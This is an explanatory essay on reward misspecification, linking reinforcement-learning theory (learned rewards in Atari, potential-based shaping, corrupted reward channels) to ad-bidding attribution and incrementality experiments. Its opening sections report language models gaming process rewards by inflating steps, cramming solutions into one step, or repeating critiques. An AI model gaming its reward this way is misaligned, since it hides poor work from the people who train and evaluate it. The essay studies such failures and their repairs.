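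Marklund and colleagues' main practical example is an experiment by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues think the learned reward gave the agent credit at the top of the ladder for the success that was supposed to follow.

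Ibarz and colleagues explain it differently. The learned reward matched the game's score only roughly over short intervals, and an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. The reward behind this failure also seems to have come from runs in which a program compared the clips by their true score, in which case human foresight can't have influenced it.

Another result from the same experiments better supports Marklund and colleagues' view. When people compared the clips, they favoured those in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues had expected this preference to help, but it produced "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

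Exploitation persisted only when Ibarz and colleagues froze the learned reward and trained a new agent on it. When annotators kept comparing new clips during training, they could rate a loop lower as soon as it became common. This is consistent with the argument's conclusion, which applies only to fixed rewards.

Similar failures have since appeared in language models. Some developers train models on maths problems using a second model that scores each reasoning step. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports "step inflation", in which models split simple operations into needless sub-steps, raising the proportion marked correct. Under another scoring rule, models put the whole solution into a single step and scored one out of one. *Stop Summation* (2025) calls one of its failures "only thinking, not solving". In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques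 kept repeating the same ones, so its reward for the process rose while its reward for the outcome fell.

The simplest repair is a penalty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 from the reward when a model reasons in circles without reaching the exact answer. But such a penalty works only against loops the designers thought of. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) ties the reward for each step to the final outcome, and its method kept working in tests where two others produced repetitive text and falling accuracy even as rewards rose.

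### Credit that the optimiser has to repay

There is a much older and more general reply. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as a rough guess at how close it is to the goal. When the optimiser moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives the true reward plus

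> γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay. When γ is 1, moving from a state with a potential of 0 to one with a potential of 25 adds 25 to the reward, and moving back subtracts 25.

Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the effect on a toy version of the bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. The bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. If the designer instead assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route and adds the change in potential to each move's reward, a step forward still gives 2, but a step back gives −4. The round trip then gives −2, as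 it did before the designer added anything.

The general proof is short, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets it out. Over a series of moves, each potential appears once with a plus sign, when the optimiser enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. After *T* moves, what remains of the added credit is

> γ^*T* × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

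If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero over time. The second term is the same for every policy, because the optimiser doesn't choose where it starts. All policies therefore gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

An optimiser also can't keep the reward for reaching a milestone by staying there. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the milestone has a potential of 100. Entering it from a state with no potential earns 99, and each further step there loses 1. If the optimiser stays forever, the discounted losses total 99 and cancel the gain. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single moves around a loop can still earn positive credit, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

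This removes the trap in the three-state example. Even if the milestone has a potential of 195, the agent gets the credit only once, when it enters, and staying there earns the true −1 per step. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a bonus for moves between states doesn't have this form, it may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### Taking back the credit for a download

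For the software firm, someone who has downloaded the guide would have a potential of $25, and someone who has bought a plan or lost interest would have a potential of zero. Without discounting, the system would receive $25 at the download. It would then receive another $475 if a sale followed, for a total of $500, or lose the $25 if no sale followed.

On average, the system then values an office manager's download at $25 and a student's at $2.50, which is what they are worth. The firm no longer pays twice for one sale, and it doesn't need to know in advance which downloaders are students. The system also now correctly chooses the follow-up ad over new downloads.

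By contrast, the system never subtracts an ordinary micro-conversion value after crediting it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee requires a potential of zero in every final state. If a downloader never returns, the $25 stays credited, which breaks that requirement.

According to Google's *About conversion adjustments*, an advertiser can retract a conversion, which removes it entirely, or restate its value. Retractions affect bidding towards a target cost or a target return, while restatements affect only bidding towards a target return. Google intends these tools for returned goods, cancelled bookings and customers whose value has changed, but a firm could also use them to withdraw credit for downloads that didn't lead to the outcome it wanted.

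The difficulty is timing. Google's *How to adjust your conversions* gives advertisers 55 days to change a conversion, but only seven if they want automated bidding to use the change. Google's other page gives the seven-day limit only for hotel ads, so it may not apply to the software firm. If it does, the firm has a week to work out which downloaders will never buy, even though two in five of its buyers take more than 90 days to buy. If it doesn't, the firm could retract every download that hasn't led to a sale by day 55 and count any later purchase in full, as long as Google still records it.

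The firm would also need to give each download an ID and match it to its sales records, and it couldn't restore a website conversion after retracting it. Other platforms may not offer the option. *Adjust already-uploaded conversions (Google only)*, a documentation page from Zernio, whose software connects to ad platforms, says that Meta and LinkedIn have no equivalent. Zernio's newer *Adjust uploaded conversions API Reference* also lists support for Microsoft Ads and Impact.

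Even with perfect records, the theorem applies only to an optimiser that maximises its total reward over time, which includes the withdrawal of the credit. A system that counts only what a click earns in its first week includes the $25 but not the withdrawal, so it behaves as if the credit were permanent. The short horizon that keeps ad bidding out of the three-state trap therefore also weakens the remedy.

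The theorem also doesn't cover losses during learning. Until the first retractions arrive, a student's download looks as good as an office manager's, and the firm loses money on the mistake. How much time shaping saves depends on how well the designer chooses the potentials.

A poor guess at a potential can't change which policy is best, because the credit cancels whatever its size. Errors that keep the credit from cancelling are more serious. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines a learned reward that measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. An exact version is equivalent to shaping with the true value as the potential, so it preserves the best policies. But small errors in an estimate can add up to a positive total reward around some loop, and the agent then repeats the loop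 and never finishes.

Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, comparing agents that maximised the estimate as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which approach would do better from whether the best loop gave a positive total reward and whether the task should end. The software firm makes this kind of error each time it loses track of a downloader, because the $25 remains in its accounts.

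Potential-based shaping also takes the true reward as given. If the firm treated a charity's sign-up as a milestone, it would withdraw the credit when no sale followed, and the system would stop looking for charities. The owners' $100 for a sign-up therefore has to go into the true reward, not the potential.

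## Credit for a sale is not the same as causing it

The bidding system counts $500 for the software firm whenever a purchase follows a click, but some of those buyers would have bought the plan without seeing an ad. So the $500 is unreliable, like the other numbers in the firm's reward, even though the firm does earn that amount on each plan.

*Attribution* is the rule that assigns credit for a conversion to earlier ads. *Incrementality* is the number of conversions that happened minus the number that would have happened without the ads. A firm can work out attribution from its records, but it can never observe how many conversions would have happened without the ads, because the same person can't both see an ad and not see it.

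Under last-click attribution, a common rule described by Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026) in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, a campaign gets credit for a conversion only if the person clicked the most recent ad within a set period, such as seven days. Data-driven attribution instead divides the credit among several ads, based on the paths that many customers have taken. Companies often rely on one of these two methods to set advertising budgets, according to *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, a TikTok paper by Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026).

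Suppose an office manager watches the software firm's video ad on Monday, clicks a banner on Wednesday, clicks a search ad on Friday and then buys a $500 plan. Last-click attribution credits the full $500 to the search ad. A data-driven rule might credit $100 to the video, $150 to the banner and $250 to the search ad. Under either rule, the ads get credit for the full $500, even if a colleague had recommended the software and the manager had decided to buy it the Sunday before.

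Suppose the firm spends $20,000 on a campaign, and attribution credits the campaign with 100 sales. At $500 each, that is a return of 2.5, above the firm's target of 2. But 80 of the 100 buyers would have bought a plan anyway. The campaign caused 20 sales, worth $10,000, so its true return is 0.5. The firm lost $10,000 on the campaign, although its report shows a gain of $30,000.

Attribution can also err in the other direction. Someone might see an ad, ignore it, and type in the firm's web address six weeks later. The ad caused the sale and gets no credit. Overall,

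> credited sales − caused sales = credited sales that would have happened anyway − caused sales that got no credit

The two errors can cancel. If the campaign had also caused 80 sales that it wasn't credited with, the return of 2.5 would be correct. The bids would still be wrong, because the system would keep paying for the 80 people who would have bought anyway and ignoring the 80 who bought because of the campaign.

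### Looking for people who were about to buy

The bid formula from the first section multiplies the chance of a conversion by its value and divides by the target T. A bid that reflected what the ad causes would be

> (chance of buying with the ad − chance of buying without it) × value / T

The two bids are equal only for people who would never have bought on their own. For everyone else the ordinary bid is too high, most of all for people who have already decided to buy.

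The firm's 100 sales might have come from two groups. Half the money went on people who searched for the firm by name. They were on their way to its website and would have clicked the free link just below the ad. This group supplied all 80 sales that would have happened anyway. The other half went on newcomers looking for invoicing software, and the ads caused all 20 of their purchases. If the firm can buy more of either group at the same price, its choices look like this:

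| $20,000 spent on | Sales credited | Sales caused | Credited return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each group | 100 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| People searching for the firm by name | 160 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Newcomers | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

As the system gets better at recognising likely buyers, it moves the campaign towards the second row. A complete shift would raise the credited return from 2.5 to 4 and reduce the true return from 0.5 to zero. In practice the shift would be partial, because a limited number of people search for a small firm by name. But the system can also find other likely buyers, such as people who looked at the pricing page yesterday or left a plan in their basket.

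Ad platforms are designed to find likely buyers. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer explain in *Close Enough?* (2022) that when an advertiser asks Facebook for conversions, Facebook searches for users who are likely to convert and uses the predicted chance of a conversion to help decide which ad wins each auction. The people who see the most ads also tend to be more active online, so they would buy more than other people even if the ads had no effect.

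Optimisation doesn't necessarily widen the error. If ads have the most influence on people who are already fairly likely to buy, a system that looks for buyers will also find persuadable people. Only experiments can show whether it does.

### eBay switches off its ads

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) describes the best-known experiments on this question. In one, eBay stopped buying ads on searches for its own name on Yahoo and MSN but kept buying them on Google. Unpaid search results replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks, and the ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

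eBay also tested ads on searches that didn't include its name, by switching them off in some regions of the United States and comparing sales with regions where they kept running. New and infrequent customers did buy more because of the ads. Regular customers didn't, but they accounted for most of the spending, and the average return was negative. Blake and colleagues estimate that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent, although the margin of error was wide. Non-experimental methods had made the returns look many times better, because people who click on search ads are often people who already intend to buy.

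This matches the pattern in the software firm's table, but eBay is an unusual advertiser because nearly everyone who searches for "eBay" is already trying to reach its site. If a little-known firm stopped buying ads on its own name, a competitor could take the top position and win some of its customers. The experiments also measured short-term sales, so they can't rule out a slower effect of the ads on how people think of the company.

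### Sales that a rival records

At eBay, ads got too much credit for sales. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (Konitzer, 2026) models the opposite case, in which an ad gets too little credit because the people it persuades buy the product on another platform. The paper's example is a short-video app with its own shop. Some viewers want the product but don't trust the app with their payment details, so they buy it from a large online marketplace that reports nothing back.

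Suppose the software firm also sells through a marketplace, and 30% of the people persuaded by its video ads buy there. If the firm can't trace any of these sales, it sees only 70% of the sales the ads cause, so a true return of 2 looks like 1.4.

The loss grows when the firm uses this figure to set its budget. Konitzer assumes that the firm keeps spending until the measured return on the last dollar falls to some minimum. Sales rise with spending, but less than proportionally: they depend on spending raised to a power β between 0 and 1. If κ is the share of sales the firm can see, then

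> actual spending / best spending = κ^(1/(1 − β))

When β is 0.5, the firm has to quadruple its spending to double its sales. At κ = 0.7, it then spends 0.7² = 49% of the best amount, so a 30% measurement error cuts the budget by about half. If the marketplace also sells ads and credits them with the diverted sales, those ads look more effective than they are and attract some of the money.

A better ad can even look worse. Suppose the firm's old video caused 100 sales, but 30 went to the marketplace and the firm could see only the other 70. A new video causes 120 sales, but the extra buyers are warier and 54 of the sales now go to the marketplace. The firm sees only 66 sales and concludes the new video has failed.

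Data-driven attribution can't fix this, because it divides credit for sales in the firm's records, which don't include these sales. Konitzer has no data on how common such diversion is, and he works for GrowthLoop, which runs the kind of experiment he recommends. Neither point affects the arithmetic, but they leave the size of the problem uncertain.

### Whether more data can replace an experiment

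A large platform knows a great deal about its users. *Close Enough?* used 663 experiments at Facebook to test whether a platform can use that knowledge to work out who would have bought anyway, without running an experiment.

The experiments used Facebook's Conversion Lift tool, which randomly divides an advertiser's audience into a test group, which can see the ads, and a control group, which can't. The advertiser's ad still competes in auctions for the control group, but if it wins, Facebook shows the runner-up's ad instead. People in the control group therefore see what they would have seen without the campaign. If 1% of the test group and 0.95% of the control group buy, the ads caused one purchase for every 2,000 people in the test group. In the median experiment, only 77% of the test group saw an ad, so the ads would have caused one purchase for every 1,540 people who saw them.

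Gordon and colleagues then set the control groups aside and tried to get the same answers by comparing people in the test group who had seen the ads with those who hadn't. They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's estimate of how likely each person was to convert. One method compared people with a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. A newer one, double machine learning, also modelled how likely each person was to buy.

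Neither method worked well. In the experiments, according to the version published in 2023, ads typically raised page views and similar early actions by 28%, middle steps such as adding an item to the basket by 19%, and final steps such as purchases by 6%. The methods' estimates were typically off by 115, 107 and 62 percentage points respectively. In the 2022 version, whose figures differ slightly, even the better method estimated a median effect on final steps of 24%, compared with 5% in the experiments.

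Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Which ad a person sees depends on the details of each auction, including who else is bidding, and platforms typically don't keep those details. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points. An individual advertiser has far less data than the researchers had.

### Predicting the results of experiments nobody ran

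Experiments work, but advertisers don't want to run one for every campaign, since each experiment withholds ads from possible customers. In their 2026 paper, Gordon and colleagues use past experiments to predict what new ones would have found. For each of 2,226 results from experiments at Meta, they calculated how many extra conversions the campaign had caused per dollar. They trained a model to predict this figure from data available without a control group, such as the campaign's settings, its cost, the share of people who saw the ads and the number of last-click conversions.

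The model's predictions for campaigns it hadn't seen had an R² of 0.88, compared with 0.19 for treating every last-click conversion as caused by the ads. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average for every campaign, and a negative value means worse than that.

Last-click conversions were nevertheless the model's most useful input. The model scored 0.46 with only the campaign settings and the overall conversion rate, and adding seven-day last-click conversions raised its score to 0.85. Campaigns with more last-click conversions per dollar usually caused more conversions per dollar, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The error in last-click counts was mainly one of scale. They overstated the effect by a factor of 1.33 on average, but the factor was 1.2 in e-commerce, 1.5 in retail and 2 in travel.

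This is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of optimisation. Meta's system was already targeting likely converters, yet the credited total was only a third too high, compared with five times too high for the software firm. But the factor of 1.33 is a net figure, because last-click attribution also misses people who saw an ad and bought without clicking. More of the credited buyers may therefore have been people who would have bought anyway than the figure suggests.

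Gordon and colleagues suggest that last-click does fairly well at Meta because people on social media are mostly browsing. If someone stops scrolling, clicks an ad and buys within a week, the ad probably had something to do with it. They warn against assuming that the result applies to search engines, where people often arrive intending to buy.

TikTok's own figures are much closer to the software firm's. TikTok advertises to attract new users, and Li and colleagues compared the number of users its attribution system credited to ads with the number that experiments showed the ads had brought in. In the eight comparisons they published in detail, the credited number was 179% to 334% too high. So at least 64% of the credited users in the best case, and at least 77% in the worst, would have come without the ads.

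Their correction also starts from experiments. A simple statistical model predicts how many users came because of the ads each day, using measures of general demand for TikTok, the calendar and the amount of advertising. In tests on later experiments, covering 18 rounds in up to eight markets, the correction removed 91% of the error. In the eight detailed comparisons, the corrected figures were between 7% too low and 10% too high. A rival method, which was meant to identify, device by device, the users who would have come anyway, gave figures between 75% too low and 58% too high.

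After TikTok's staff used the corrected figures to shift their budgets, the share of credited users who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. The correction may also leave ads under-credited when attribution misses some of their effect. When ads cause more new users than attribution credits them with, Li and colleagues treat the result as a warning sign to investigate and don't use it to correct the figures for individual campaigns.

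### How much better the decisions get

The gap between 0.88 and 0.19 matters less when advertisers use these figures only to decide whether a campaign was worth its cost, as most do. Gordon and colleagues found that their model led to a different verdict from the experiment in 8–12% of campaigns, and last-click did so in 12–20%. But last-click often rated failed campaigns as successes and rarely rated successful ones as failures, so an advertiser who relies on it will tend to keep spending on ads that don't work.

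The model was also less accurate on campaigns unlike those it had learned from:

| Campaigns to predict | R² with similar campaigns in the training data | R² without them |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers with no earlier experiments | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Travel companies | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 2020 campaigns, predicted from 2019 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Small advertisers | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The last row is based on only 55 results from small advertisers. Still, a small software firm that has never run an experiment is poorly placed to rely on a model like this, and it couldn't build its own. The model scored 0.37 when it learned from 50 experiments and needed 400 to reach 0.72, and in practice only a platform has that many.

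### What an experiment counts, and who runs it

Experiments solve a large part of this problem. An experiment compares total sales in two groups, so it doesn't have to trace anyone's path from an ad to a purchase. The comparison removes the 80 buyers who needed no ad, and it includes the person who typed in the web address six weeks later if the experiment is still running then.

The sale does have to appear in the records. Conversion Lift counts what the advertiser's tracking code reports from the advertiser's own pages, so it would normally miss marketplace purchases in both groups. Konitzer proves that diverted sales don't affect an experiment's result, but his proof assumes that the firm's data include every purchase, wherever it happened, which is hard for many firms to achieve.

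An experiment can also overstate an ad's effect by ending too early. If the ad persuades someone to buy in March instead of April, an experiment that ends in March counts a sale the firm would have had anyway. Li and colleagues adjust for this, sometimes with a fixed correction chosen in advance.

People in the two groups may also talk to each other. If someone who saw the software firm's ad passes the guide to a colleague in the control group, the colleague's purchase makes the ad look less effective. Gordon and colleagues don't expect much of this in Facebook's experiments. Such sharing seems more likely with office software, which people choose together, than with shoes.

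Some charities would have found the free edition without the ads, and the $100 the owners assign to a sign-up should count only for those that wouldn't have. If the firm records which charities use the software, an experiment can also estimate how many of them the ads brought in, but not how much each one is worth to the owners.

Meta itself runs Conversion Lift on the ads it sells and reports the results to advertisers at no extra charge. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed that a bug had given advertisers incorrect conversion figures from its experiments for about a year. The error was apparently an accident, but advertisers depended on Facebook to find it and tell them.

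Much of the research has similar ties. Moakler works at Meta, and Gordon and Zettelmeyer once worked there part-time and now hold posts at Amazon alongside their university ones. Their results are unfavourable to the industry's usual methods, which is some reassurance. An advertiser can also run a test without the platform's help by switching off its ads in some regions, as eBay did. But a firm with 100 sales a month would struggle to tell the result from chance.

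### Bidding on what an ad causes

Measuring incrementality doesn't change the bids until somebody puts it into the reward. The large platforms differ in how far they have gone.

Google's *Strengthen media measurement and ROI clarity with incrementality testing improvements* (2025) announced that an incrementality experiment that might once have cost upwards of $100,000 could now cost $5,000. Google presents these experiments as a way to evaluate campaigns and plan budgets. But its automated bidding optimises for conversions or conversion value, according to Google's *About Smart Bidding*, and neither depends on whether the ad caused the conversion.

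A Google advertiser can apply the result manually. If an experiment shows that ads caused one in five of the software firm's credited sales, the firm can enter $100 as the value of a sale instead of $500, which lowers the reported return from 2.5 to the true 0.5. But people who search for the firm by name still bring in four times as many credited sales per dollar as newcomers, so the system still prioritises them. Ads caused all the newcomers' sales, so the firm's original bids for them were right, and it now bids a fifth of what it should for them.

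The firm would need to run a separate experiment on each group, then enter zero for one and $500 for the other. The two audiences for the free guide posed the same problem, but sales records alone were enough to identify the students as the worse audience, whereas here the records make the worse group look better.

Amazon uses a version of the prediction model described above. Gordon and colleagues report that the model calibrates Amazon's attribution system to experimental results, and the system then divides credit among individual ads. This gives advertisers better figures for deciding where to spend, but the method as described only assigns credit and does not include a bidding strategy.

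Meta has gone furthest, with an option called "incremental attribution" that changes what its system tries to maximise. *Incremental Attribution Explained* (Loomer, 2025) dates the option to the spring of 2025. Social Media Today quotes Meta's explanation that it directs ads towards incremental conversions, using models that "predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad". PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains* reports that within seven months the option was bringing in revenue at a rate of several billion dollars a year.

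For the software firm, a reward of this kind would give the system little or nothing for people who search for the firm by name, which would steer it towards newcomers. This addresses the cause of the problem, while a better attribution report only describes it. The revenue shows that advertisers have adopted the option, but not that its predictions are accurate.

Predictions of incremental conversions are harder to check than predictions of ordinary ones. Meta can compare a predicted purchase with an actual one, but it can never observe whether a particular purchase would have happened without the ad, so it can only check its average predictions against experiments. As with lead scores, the system will favour customers for whom the model overestimates the ad's effect, even if the model is right on average. An advertiser who switches to incremental bidding therefore still needs to run experiments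 after the system has had time to change whom it reaches.

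## Value that never reaches the optimiser's data

An experiment can correct how much credit ads get for recorded sales, but some effects of an ad never reach the bidding system in a usable form. An effect may be too small to distinguish from normal variation in sales. It may go unrecorded, as when a customer orders by phone or a charity recommends the software to another organisation. Or the ad and the sale may both be recorded, but privacy rules or technical limits prevent anyone from linking them.

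### Effects lost in the noise

In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online ads. They measured return on investment as the profit from extra sales minus the cost of the ads, divided by that cost, so an ad that does nothing returns −100% and one that breaks even returns 0%. Although most of the experiments reached more than a million people, the median confidence interval for the return was over 100 percentage points wide. An estimated return of 20% would typically have been consistent with anything from a 30% loss to a 70% profit.

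An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works out how many of the experiments were large enough to answer three questions reliably:

| Question | Experiments that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the ads do anything at all? | 10 of 25 |
| Did the campaign return 50%, or only break even? | 3 of 25 |
| Did the campaign return 10%, or only break even? | None |

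The difficulty is that people buy rarely and spend a lot when they do. In a typical retail experiment, customers spent $7 each on average, but the standard deviation was $75. The ads cost 14 cents a person. If the retailer keeps half of each sale as margin, the ads have to raise sales by 28 cents a person to break even and by 35 cents to return 25%. To tell these two results apart, the retailer has to detect a difference of 7 cents. The usual formula for the size of such an experiment is

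> people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With $75 and $0.07, the answer is about 18 million people in each group. Showing the ads to one of those groups would cost $2.5 million, nearly as much as all 25 experiments together. Finding out whether the ads had any effect is much easier, because the difference to detect is the whole 35 cents, which takes about 720,000 people in each group.

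Lewis and Rao reduced the noise somewhat by accounting for customers' past purchases. They also caution that their results may not apply to small firms. But by the same formula, the software firm has little chance of measuring its ads' return. If one person in a thousand buys a $500 plan without seeing an ad, and the ads again cost 14 cents a person, the firm needs more than 3 million people in each group to tell a 25% return from breaking even. The two groups together would buy over 6,000 plans, more than five years of sales at 100 a month.

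Enough data overcomes noise. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) reports small experiments on the campaigns of more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Most were too small to show much individually, but together they gave a median cost of $38.16 for each extra customer. A platform can therefore learn how well ads work in general, even when most of its advertisers can't tell whether their own ads pay.

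### Sales and harms that nobody records

More data doesn't help when the effect happens somewhere the records don't cover. Lewis and Reiley (2014), in *Online ads and offline sales*, ran an experiment with 1.6 million customers of a large retailer and found that online ads raised purchases by 5%. Of that increase, 93% came from physical shops, and 78% came from people who never clicked an ad. A bidding system that received only online sales would have counted 7 cents of each extra dollar of sales, so a true return of $2 for every $1 spent on ads would have looked like 14 cents.

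Lewis and Reiley could see the shop sales in their research because they had matched the retailer's customer records with Yahoo's. In another experiment, described in INFORMS's *Over 80% of online ad effect is on offline sales*, 84% of the increase in sales was offline. Reiley commented that the retailer might otherwise have spent too little on online ads. The offline share would presumably be smaller for a business that sells mainly online.

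The software firm can deal with phone orders by asking callers how they heard about it, but recommendations are harder. Suppose one in ten charities using the free edition persuades another organisation to buy a plan, so that each charity using it brings in $50 on average, on top of whatever value the owners place on its use of the software. The sale appears in the accounts, but the credit goes to whichever ad the buyer clicked, so the system learns to buy more of that ad and nothing about the sales that charities bring in.

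Harm is even less visible. If an ad puts someone off the firm for good, the records show only that they didn't buy, like almost everyone else who saw it.

### When the link to the ad breaks

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before combining a person's data with other companies' data for advertising. Apple releases an identifier that lets different companies recognise the same device only if the person agrees. Without it, an ad platform may have a record of the ad and the advertiser may have a record of the sale, but neither can easily tell that the two records belong to the same phone. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that 11–15% of people agreed after the launch and cites an industry estimate of 38% for early 2026.

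That share may change again, because competition authorities object that Apple treats its own advertising more leniently than other companies'. In August 2026 Apple agreed with the German authority to remove a warning symbol and the word "tracking" from the request, and Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Poland's regulator also ordered changes in October, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple's App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026).

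Aridor, Che and colleagues studied the effects of this loss of data in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*. They found that people clicked 37% less often on Meta ads optimised for conversions after Apple introduced the request. Online retailers that depended heavily on Meta lost between 8% and 40% of their revenue relative to less exposed firms, and smaller firms bore most of the loss.

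Advertisers moved spending to Google, which could still follow people across its own services, such as search, YouTube and Maps, as UCLA Anderson Review points out. This was partly sensible, because Meta's targeting had got worse. But some of Meta's missing conversions had probably still happened and were just no longer tracked, and advertisers couldn't easily tell how many from the reports.

Wernerfelt and colleagues measured the effect on targeting separately. For a small part of each campaign, they told Meta's system to maximise clicks, which Meta can always see, instead of purchases on the advertiser's site, and tested this version experimentally too. The median cost of an extra customer rose 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, and about 90% of campaigns did worse. Clicks were still a better substitute than in Dalessandro and colleagues' 2012 tests, where clicks predicted purchases no better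 than chance. The experiment measures the loss to one advertiser while its rivals keep their data, so it doesn't show what would happen if all of them lost it. Two of the researchers worked at Meta at the time.

Counts can be too high even when broken links hide some sales, because undeserved credit can outweigh the missing sales. PPC Land's *Meta's Suite of Truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact* reports Meta's claim that common attribution rules undervalue its ads by a median of 31%. But Gordon and colleagues found that last-click counts overstated the effect of Meta's ads by a third on average. Meta has an interest in the higher valuation, but the right correction may also depend on the attribution rule and the advertiser.

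On the web, the link often depends on third-party cookies, small files that a company other than the site's owner stores in a browser and can read again on other sites. Some browsers block them by default. Google planned to remove them from Chrome and built replacements that released only limited information, including noisy or aggregated reports of conversions, but in 2024 it decided to keep the cookies.

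In *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) announced that Google would retire most of its replacements for third-party cookies, including the one for attribution, partly because few companies used them. Google still supports work on a shared web standard for attribution. In *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) checked 10,000 of the most popular websites every week for six months and found that 75% still used third-party cookies. An advertiser in 2026 can therefore often trace a customer who uses Chrome, but not one who saw the ad in an iPhone app and refused to be tracked.

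Platforms fill some of the gaps with modelled conversions, but these estimates depend on assumptions about the people they can't trace. Suppose 1,000 iPhone users click the software firm's ad and 380 allow tracking. If 2% of those 380 buy a plan, the firm has about 8 traceable sales. A model that assumes the other 620 behave the same way adds about 12 more. But if people who refuse tracking buy only half as often, it should add about 6. A more sophisticated model can't tell which figure is right from the same records, because they don't link any of the 620 to a purchase. The firm could compare the estimate with its total sales, but it would need to know how many of those sales came from other sources.

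### Two actions with the same data

Suppose the software firm has two versions of an ad, a plain one and one that covers the whole page until the reader closes it. Both bring in the same number of clicks, downloads and recorded sales per $1,000 spent. The bidding system gets no data on whether the intrusive version also puts people off, so that fewer of them phone the firm a year later, or helps them remember the firm's name, so that more of them phone.

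Any reward computed from the system's data must then be the same for both versions, whatever conversion values the firm enters. The same is true if the reward comes from human raters who see only part of what happened. The optimiser will choose between the ads on some other basis, such as price, and will buy only the intrusive version if it costs a cent less.

How much can this cost? Let *d* be the difference in true value between the two ads. In one possible case the plain ad is worth *d* more, and in the other the intrusive ad is. The data are the same in both cases, so any rule that relies on them must choose the plain ad with the same probability *p* in both. Its expected loss is

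> (1 − *p*) × *d* if the plain ad is better
>
> *p* × *d* if the intrusive ad is better

The expected losses in the two cases add up to *d*, so the larger one is at least *d*/2. If the difference is $1,000, or two plans, every rule has an expected loss of at least $500 in one of the cases. Tossing a coin makes the expected loss $500 in each case. Always choosing the plain ad loses nothing in one case and $1,000 in the other.

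*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general version for an agent that takes many steps and observes a reward that may be wrong. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Every world has a mirror world in which each true reward *r* is replaced by 1 − *r* and the errors change so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. So the worst-case loss of any policy is at least half the largest loss that any policy could suffer.

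Their example is a household robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower, perhaps because water has short-circuited its sensor. It could bake cakes instead, but its data can't show whether the shower reward or the cake reward is the faulty one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a simpler case, with two states and no information about which of them is valuable. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) applies the theorem to agents that learn a person's goals from behaviour. If the person's mistakes could take any form, any behaviour is compatible with any goals.

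Everitt and colleagues admit that their result isn't surprising. If every kind of error is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true one. Real records are more reliable, since a recorded $500 sale usually is a $500 sale. The argument about the two ads assumes much less, only that the data don't show one difference.

### Would more data or a cleverer optimiser help?

The problem may not shrink as an advertiser's system gains experience. *Partial monitoring* is the theory of learners that see some signal after each decision but not how well they did. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) describes a game it calls "hopeless", in which one of two actions is right and the feedback is the same whatever happens. The learner's total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because no round gives it any information about which action is right.

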